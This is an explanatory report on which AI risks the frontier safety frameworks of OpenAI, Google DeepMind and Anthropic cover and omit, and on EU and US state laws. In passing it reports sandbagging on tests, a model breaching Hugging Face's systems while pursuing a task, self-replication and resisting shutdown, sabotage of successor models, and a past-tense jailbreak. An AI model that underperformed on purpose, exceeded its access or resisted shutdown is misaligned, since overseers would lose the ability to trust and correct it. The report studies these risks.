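# Risks from general-purpose AI that fall outside current safety frameworks

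## What is a frontier safety framework, and how can a risk fall outside one?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The companies that write these frameworks are called frontier developers because they build the most capable general-purpose AI of their time. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks concentrate on a few dangers, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that operate or do research with little human direction. General-purpose models can cause harm in many other ways, some of which no current framework covers.

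### Why the list of harms stays open

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The same model may write software, summarise a contract, answer a question about a rash and operate a computer on someone's behalf.

The maker of an insulin pump knows what the pump is for, who will wear it and what it connects to, so engineers can list most of what could go wrong: too much insulin, too little, a flat battery, an alarm that fails to sound. Established safety standards rely on this kind of knowledge. Under these standards, an organisation begins by defining a system's purpose, boundaries and likely users, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Regulators can then set numerical risk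 thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

Most AI risk standards were written when AI systems were narrow and had one defined use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot start from a single use, because other firms retrain the model for their own sectors and build it into products. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to map the resulting supply chains.

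The developer also does not fully know what the model can do. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it much better at some tasks. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) cite this as a warning in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Small changes in how a model is used can matter too. Researchers have got past a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason they think tests before release cannot anticipate every failure.

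Developers cannot list every harm that general-purpose AI might cause, but they can identify a few dangers grave enough to prepare for in advance. Frontier safety frameworks are an attempt to do that.

### From a danger to a decision

Biological weapons are the clearest example of how the parts of a framework fit together, because nearly every framework covers them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compares the frameworks and reproduces the passages on biological weapons from the three earliest.

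The company first names a risk domain, an area of danger such as biology. It then writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model could lead to a specific harm. In its 2024 threat model for biology, Google DeepMind argued roughly that many dangerous biological agents are out of reach for non-experts because they don't know how harmful the agents are or how to acquire and misuse them. A language model that filled those gaps by providing attack strategies or detailed instructions, it argued, would make society much more vulnerable to deadly attacks by amateurs.

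The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must test the AI model more closely or add safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels for CBRN weapons. At Low, a model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. At Medium, it gives existing experts meaningful extra help with a known threat. At High, it gives such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. At Critical, anyone could make a known weapon with the model's help, or the model could complete the engineering work itself once connected to the right equipment.

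The next step is evaluation. Testers try to draw out the most that the model can do, because a model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it. They also need a baseline for comparison, such as a search engine. In August 2024 METR reported that models at the time could give detailed advice relevant to a biological weapon, but were little more help than a search engine. That finding is now dated. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

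Suppose tests show that a student with one biology course could make a known agent with the model's help. This puts the model at High on OpenAI's 2023 scale. The company then adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and others limit what users can get from it, such as filters, monitoring and checks on who has access. The company then scores the model again. If the score has fallen to Medium, the company may release the model. If it is still High, the company may continue developing the model but may not release it. The company could not continue developing a model that stayed at Critical. Some frameworks call for a safety case at this point, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

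Researchers call this structure an if-then commitment. In practice, it is rarely clear whether the "if" condition has been met. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called the assessment preliminary but still paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

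A capability threshold measures what a model can do, and the company uses this as a proxy for risk. Aviation regulators consider how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. A capability threshold measures neither, and it takes little account of factors outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack. Ziosi and colleagues add that the method is poorly suited to some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, which may not show up in a model's performance on any test.

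### Where frameworks came from

Shevlane and colleagues set out much of the reasoning behind frontier safety frameworks in May 2023, before any company had published one. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and policy institutes. They asked developers to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is prone to use them for harm. The second question concerns misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intend. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned.

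They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation. They used "extreme" to mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order.

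The paper also left out harm from models that do important tasks incompetently, for which older tests existed, and structural risk. Structural risk is harm that arises from interactions among many people, firms and AI systems, with no single actor or model at fault. Testing a model reveals little about such harm, because so much depends on the world around the model. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a summary for general readers, Shevlane (2023) conceded that some risks "could slip through the net" for this reason.

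Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks later in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored them for SaferAI, a research organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

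By then the frameworks had begun to enter the law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

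Companies keep changing their frameworks. In 2025, OpenAI cut the scale in its framework to two levels, High and Critical. It was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Four ways to fall outside

A risk can fall outside a framework because it belongs to none of the framework's domains. Most of the twelve companies monitor between two and four domains, which Stelling and colleagues group as cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is the use of AI to distort what people believe or do, on a scale that causes serious harm. Loss of control is a state in which people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Few companies cover all four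 domains, so whether a risk is covered depends on the company. For example, a campaign that used a chatbot to mislead millions of voters would fall within a domain of Google DeepMind's framework but none of OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other measures, including the company's rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. (Help Net Security still incorrectly listed persuasion among the framework's areas in August 2026.) None of the twelve frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate has a separate domain for political strategy, one of the nine capabilities from 2023.

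The definition of severe harm can also exclude a risk. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and it tracks only risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". Slow harm that society could still reverse does not qualify, however many people it affects. An example would be a companion chatbot that leaves many of its users a little lonelier each year, with no death or disaster traceable to it.

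A company's threshold also affects which sudden harms its framework covers. xAI's threshold for misuse, which applies to weapons of mass destruction and to cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure, is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed five hundred people would pass that threshold but would not meet OpenAI's definition. Some companies also look beyond catastrophic risks. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out NVIDIA and Cohere for emphasizing domain-specific risks.

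A company's framework may name a risk that none of its tests can detect. For example, a model that recognised a biology exam as a test and deliberately answered badly would score below the framework's threshold despite having the knowledge. Researchers call this sandbagging and have observed it in experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

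Tests can miss a risk even when a model isn't concealing anything. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm and found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well as more reliable ones on standard benchmarks. A developer that relied on the benchmarks would have missed the difference, whatever domains its framework listed.

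Finally, harm can arise at a stage that the framework does not cover. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. A rule that applies only at release does not cover an unreleased model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

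Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a highly capable model could need evaluation even before internal use, notably as a coding assistant for AI researchers. The Seoul commitments asked for assessment before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards against High capabilities by deployment, and required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. SB 53 goes further by requiring developers' frameworks to address internal deployment as well.

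These gaps can overlap. OpenAI's 2025 update placed long-range autonomy and sandbagging in "research categories", areas that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking and for which it was still developing threat models and tests. If a model hid its skill at long, independent tasks while engineers used it in-house, the risk would belong to no tracked domain, tests would miss it, and any damage would occur before release. Structural risks also tend to combine gaps. If hospitals, banks and schools all depend on one model, a single fault can affect all of them at once. A framework based on the abilities of individual models has no obvious domain for that dependence, and no test of the model will measure it.

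### Risks nobody foresaw and risks left out

Some risks fall outside a framework because nobody has thought of them, and others because a company left them out even though researchers had described them well. Shevlane and colleagues listed unknown threat models among the limits of their method, because very capable models might find ways to pursue their goals that no one had anticipated. The natural response to unknown risks is open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for any new danger instead of checking for a listed one. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether companies had committed to such a process, and none scored above 10 per cent, though Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA hinted that their testing might find something new.

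Most of the risks in this debate are of the second kind. The 2023 paper named structural risk but set it aside, and it listed persuasion as a dangerous capability two years before OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. The *International AI Safety Report* has whole sections on the labour market and human autonomy. These risks are already documented, but the frameworks rarely give the company's reason for leaving them out. In the SaferAI review, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for documenting such reasons, and even OpenAI, which publishes its criteria for inclusion, did not explain how the excluded categories fail them. Cohere did explain why it rejected radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks. It considers the studies of their likelihood too immature in method and lacking in adequate threat models. Critics can dispute that judgement, whereas most of the other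 omissions are not explained well enough to challenge.

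## How do developers decide which risks their frameworks cover?

OpenAI uses five published criteria to choose the risks in its framework. Google works backwards from severe harms to the abilities a model would need to cause them. Anthropic concentrates on the catastrophes it considers most important. Their lists differ. For example, OpenAI and Google set a threshold for cyberattacks but Anthropic doesn't, and only Google sets one that covers nuclear weapons.

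### OpenAI's five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three risk domains, which the company calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research and so may help to improve itself. A risk must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category.

The risk must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from frontier AI to a severe harm. It must be measurable, so that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm. It must be severe by OpenAI's definition, given earlier. It must be net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using tools available in about 2021. Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or no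 feasible measure can remedy it.

The "net new" criterion covers more than its name suggests, because OpenAI counts the scale of the harm, its cost and the person responsible as part of the outcome. People made chemical weapons long before 2021, but the risk would still count as net new if a model enabled someone with only basic training to make one, which the tools of 2021 could not have done.

The final criterion can be met in either of two ways, so a slow harm can qualify if nobody could undo it. OpenAI's case for tracking AI self-improvement depends on this. Faster AI research would not hurt anyone immediately, but OpenAI fears an acceleration that is hard to track, with severe effects that are difficult to predict and perhaps impossible to reverse.

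OpenAI sets no minimum probability for "plausible", so someone has to judge whether a described route to disaster qualifies. OpenAI calls its overall process "holistic". It draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, approves the threat models for Tracked Categories. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Outsiders can see the criteria but may still be unable to predict how OpenAI will apply them to a new risk.

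### Two cases: biological weapons and autonomous replication

Biological weapons meet all of the framework's criteria, and its text explains how. A model could cause harm by giving a novice the help needed to make a known agent. OpenAI divides this work into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The risk is measurable because specialists have written tests for these stages, with questions on matters such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. OpenAI also tests whether a model can use relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials online.

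On severity, OpenAI points to new biological agents comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. Such agents spread easily and kill many of the people they infect, so an attack could cause millions of deaths. OpenAI tests for novelty by comparing a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It also says that society has few safeguards against such an agent, so the risk meets the final criterion.

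Chemical weapons are in the same category as biological weapons but get less attention. OpenAI considers them potentially less severe, gives priority to biological tests, and uses the results of those tests as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually strong in chemistry and weak in biology could in principle score lower than it should.

Autonomous replication, which OpenAI calls Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, does not meet the company's criteria. A model with this ability could survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running and growing. It could also commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm, on instruction or on its own initiative.

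Under that definition, the risk automatically meets the severity criterion. It is probably also net new, since no program in 2021 could run and expand its own operations in this way without human operators. A model with copies on many computers and the ability to resist shutdown might also be impossible to remove. The remaining criteria, plausibility and measurability, are harder to meet. OpenAI says it does not track autonomous replication because the threat models are not mature enough. Someone would have to explain, step by step, how a model gets from renting its own servers to causing thousands of deaths.

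OpenAI makes this harder by counting only harm from autonomous replication that does not use an ability from a Tracked Category. A self-copying model that broke into a data centre would fall under cybersecurity, and one that helped to build a biological weapon would fall under biology. That leaves models that cause a disaster by other means, such as fraud on an enormous scale. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it also excludes the routes to harm that researchers understand best.

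The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a decision similar to OpenAI's from October 2024. Anthropic had treated autonomous replication as a threshold that would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it no longer thought that the abilities, at the level it had first described, called for those safeguards. Both companies made their decisions before the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents worked for long periods without supervision.

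### What a Research Category changes

OpenAI placed autonomous replication in a second tier, the Research Categories, along with long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It commits to improving the threat models and tests for all five, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework.

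Some abilities are in this tier because OpenAI cannot yet measure them rigorously. Others would not cause severe harm directly but could defeat the safeguards against other harms. Sandbagging, for example, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, makes the results unreliable. If this happens, OpenAI plans to find a test that overcomes the deception, or else to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

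A model that reaches High in a Tracked Category needs safeguards before release, whereas a Research Category has no thresholds of its own. Some abilities in the Research Categories still affect the safeguards required elsewhere. For example, if testers find that a model tends to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the protections against tracked risks would still work. For autonomous replication, the only response OpenAI lists is to make it a Tracked Category.

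OpenAI's 2025 decision to move nuclear weapons out of its tracked tier shows how much the measurability criterion matters. OpenAI argued that a working weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The physical barriers affect how likely the harm is, but the need for a classified setting only limits OpenAI's ability to test for it. OpenAI still expects nuclear risks to be much more serious than radiological ones and says it will prioritise them in its research.

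A dispute over the boundary between the tiers began in February 2026, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply required misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. These safeguards protect against the model's own conduct rather than a malicious user's. OpenAI replied that they applied only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

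The framework's wording allows both readings. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in OpenAI's description of the danger, which is that an autonomous model with strong cyber skills could get past the company's monitoring. The list of safeguards for a model at High, which sits beside that description, includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use but contains no condition about autonomy.

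Under OpenAI's interpretation, a Research Category determined whether a safeguard in a Tracked Category applied, even though the company was still working out how to test for the ability that the Research Category covered. The question became more urgent after the Hugging Face breach that summer. Fortune notes that the models involved reportedly operated independently for days, which seems to count as long-range autonomy.

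### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra as reasons for the company's August 2026 decision to revise its safety framework. OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but it had not finished the update. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said on 28 September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices,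 and no completed rewrite seems to have appeared by mid-November.

OpenAI's practices suggest what a new version of its framework might contain. Since August, OpenAI has required automated monitoring whenever it evaluates models or trains them by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for good results), if the work involves tools and the model is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitoring checks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model also had to pass a safety review before it moved from research to internal use, and another before external release.

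These rules depend on what a model does and where the company is using it. Staff can respond to an agent that steals data during training without first deciding which Tracked Category the theft belongs to. If OpenAI writes the rules into its framework, the framework will cover some misconduct that currently has no domain. The rules would do little about a harm that involves no misconduct, such as one that builds up as millions of people use a model as OpenAI intended.

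### Google's paths to severe harm

OpenAI says its five criteria draw partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Meta's framework starts by identifying possible disasters, then considers the model's abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of the Google DeepMind framework, follows a similar order.

Google first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each one, and that set defines a Critical Capability Level. Suppose a severe cyberattack required a model to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, and stay hidden in the network afterwards. Google would set the level at the point where a model has all three abilities, because a model with only two could not complete the attack.

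The method has produced misuse levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. A fourth domain combines machine learning research with misalignment. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google, unlike OpenAI, does not define "severe" with a number.

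Google uses tests called early warning evaluations to check how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. Because a model may improve between assessments, Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. When a model crosses this threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan.

Google treats a model that has reached none of its levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release. It reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to the harmful scenarios. This is sound for the scenarios Google has analysed, but not for any it missed, because a model could have every ability a missed scenario requires and still be below every level. Google says it continues to look for further domains, so it does not claim that the current four are complete.

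Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, added a lower tier called Tracked Capability Levels. (OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories are the higher of its two tiers.) A model reaches a Tracked Capability Level when it could cause significant but less than severe harm. Google has defined one for CBRN weapons, involving the same kind of attacker as the critical level but a less destructive result. It has not yet defined one for cyberattack or manipulation.

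Google's other Tracked Capability Level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of the setting it runs in, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from internal uses that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security systems or automating its AI research. Google does not require a safety case at this level, although it does at a critical level.

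The lower tier therefore covers some dangers earlier and includes some smaller harms, but only in domains that Google had already named, so it adds no coverage for significant harms in other domains.

Google and OpenAI also disagree about how to handle harm that develops slowly. Google acknowledges that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than some other harms and that society has ways to defend itself, and it treats these as reasons not to impose the most expensive security measures. It still keeps manipulation in its framework, with a level it labels exploratory, whereas OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria and left it out.

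### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic has revised its policy several times in 2026, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately does not define it numerically. The policy sets four thresholds.

Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world with the necessary expertise.

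In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February, the threshold for novel weapons covered those with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May to include weapons with effects comparable to the pandemic's, but the new text also describes more narrowly the kind of help that counts.

The third threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, depends partly on how people use a model. It covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and hide what they are doing. The fear is that such a system could carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors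 or with the evidence about their safety.

The same model could fall below this threshold when used as a public chatbot and above it when used for engineering work with access to a company's training systems. This partly addresses the complaint that capability thresholds ignore everything outside the model.

The final threshold covers automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because current systems are likely to be strongest there and partly because progress is easier to assess. It also argues that faster AI research could bring on the other dangers very quickly. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

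Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or manipulation, and it has no checklist like OpenAI's that would show why. Instead, it promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must explain the criteria the company used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two can differ widely, as they do for novel weapons. On its own, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses. Its current protections include automated filters, access controls and payments to outsiders who find ways past the filters. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them.

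Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their models will not make such an attack significantly more likely. This would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale published by RAND, a research organisation, and defences that even a well-funded attacker could not reliably defeat. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard unconditionally, because if careful developers stopped while competitors carried on with weak protections, the careless companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

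Anthropic can therefore list a risk without firmly promising to meet the standard it considers necessary. OpenAI and Google also say they may take other developers' models into account, but neither separates the two standards in this way.

### Where the lists agree and differ

The table compares the frameworks that the three companies wrote for themselves. OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers a somewhat different list of risks, including harmful manipulation.

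| Risk domain | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked Category | Critical and tracked levels | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Included with chemical and biological weapons | No threshold |
| Cyberattack | Tracked Category | Critical level | No threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Critical level, exploratory | No threshold |
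| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked Category | Two critical levels | One threshold |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Four Research Categories | Tracked level; also part of the AI research domain | One threshold |

The only risks with a full threshold at all three companies are those from chemical and biological weapons and from AI research. All three also list misalignment, but Anthropic gives it a threshold, Google gives it a tracked level, and OpenAI treats it as a group of abilities under research.

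Comparisons by the SaferAI reviewers and the *International AI Safety Report* indicate that frameworks across the wider industry cover much the same risks. The frameworks also share many procedures. The common elements that METR lists include efforts to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, a timetable for testing, conditions for halting development, internal and external oversight, and regular updates, though METR adds that each policy is unique.

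All three companies also measure at least some of the danger against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a long series of small improvements could make biological weapons much easier to build even though no single model appeared to add much over the one before it.

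Drift can recur when a company later decides which safeguards to apply. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep stronger safeguards than the other developer. Google likewise considers whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already available, since its own release would then add less risk. Each company might be right that its own release adds little risk, even as the combined risk from all the releases grows.

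### What the selection rules leave out

Every rule described here starts from what a model can do or, in one of Anthropic's thresholds, what it has access to. This makes structural risk hard to include. Google comes closest by saying that AI research abilities could increase structural risks as well as risks from misuse and misalignment, but it does not give structural risk its own domain.

Each developer's rules also exclude some risks. OpenAI sets no threshold for a risk it cannot measure, or for a slow harm that society could still repair. Google's method cannot set a capability level for a path to harm that nobody has foreseen, and it deliberately leaves out minor paths. Anthropic's policy covers only global catastrophes, so a disaster that killed several thousand people in one country might meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but be too small for Anthropic's policy.

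The companies defend the narrow scope as a way to concentrate effort. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI abilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it sets a high bar so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention. Anthropic says it never designed its policy to be comprehensive and wants to keep it focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Google says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, because strict security can slow innovation. All three say that other policies deal with lesser harms.

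There is a good practical argument for this. A threshold can delay a valuable product, so the people who apply it need to be able to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's repeated revisions to its research threshold show how difficult that can be, even for a risk the company takes very seriously. Adding dozens of vaguer thresholds could leave a company with little idea of when to act.

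The ease of testing for a danger is a poor guide to its size. OpenAI lowered the status of nuclear weapons in its framework partly because it could not study them outside a classified setting, and that restriction would apply even if the danger were growing. Companies could instead set a provisional capability level, as Google has for manipulation. Google admits that the research is at an early stage and that the level may change substantially. A company that waits for a reliable test has no agreed point at which to act until the research is done.

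## What do laws add to the risks that developers chose for themselves?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to address specific risks. The EU's list of risks is the broadest and includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework three months before the EU published the list. The state laws mostly cover risks that companies already tracked and apply only to harm from a single incident.

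### The European list

The EU's AI Act treats a risk specific to the most capable models as systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the firms that build on a model.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns this definition into a list. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four "specified" systemic risks. Companies that sign must always assess these four, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

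- **CBRN:** enabling accidents as well as attacks.
- **Loss of control:** losing control of a model, for example through misalignment, deception or self-replication.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, by aiming persuasion, deception or personalised messages at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

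The definition of manipulation covers more than elections. An attempt to deceive a single central banker could count, because the target makes high-stakes decisions. The Code emphasizes long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The Code's examples include major accidents and risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. It also mentions discrimination, animal welfare and the concentration of power. None of these has its own domain in the frameworks that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote.

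The Code also treats slow harm differently from OpenAI, whose criteria require harm to be immediate or irremediable. In the Code, speed and difficulty of reversal are "contributing characteristics", which inform the search for risks, but a risk can qualify without either.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has duties under the AI Act and must show by other means that it meets them. The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

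### The three state laws

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

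- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, if a person did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds in the legal definition are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the legal definition covers only harm that occurs through certain routes, which narrows it considerably. Suppose a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack that did $2 billion of damage to a hospital network. The attack would seem to fall outside the cyberattack route because the gang supervised the model closely. The EU Code would cover it, because its definition includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

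SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

The state defines the harm, but each company decides how capable a model must be before it acts. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and assesses its thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

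Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked specificity. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

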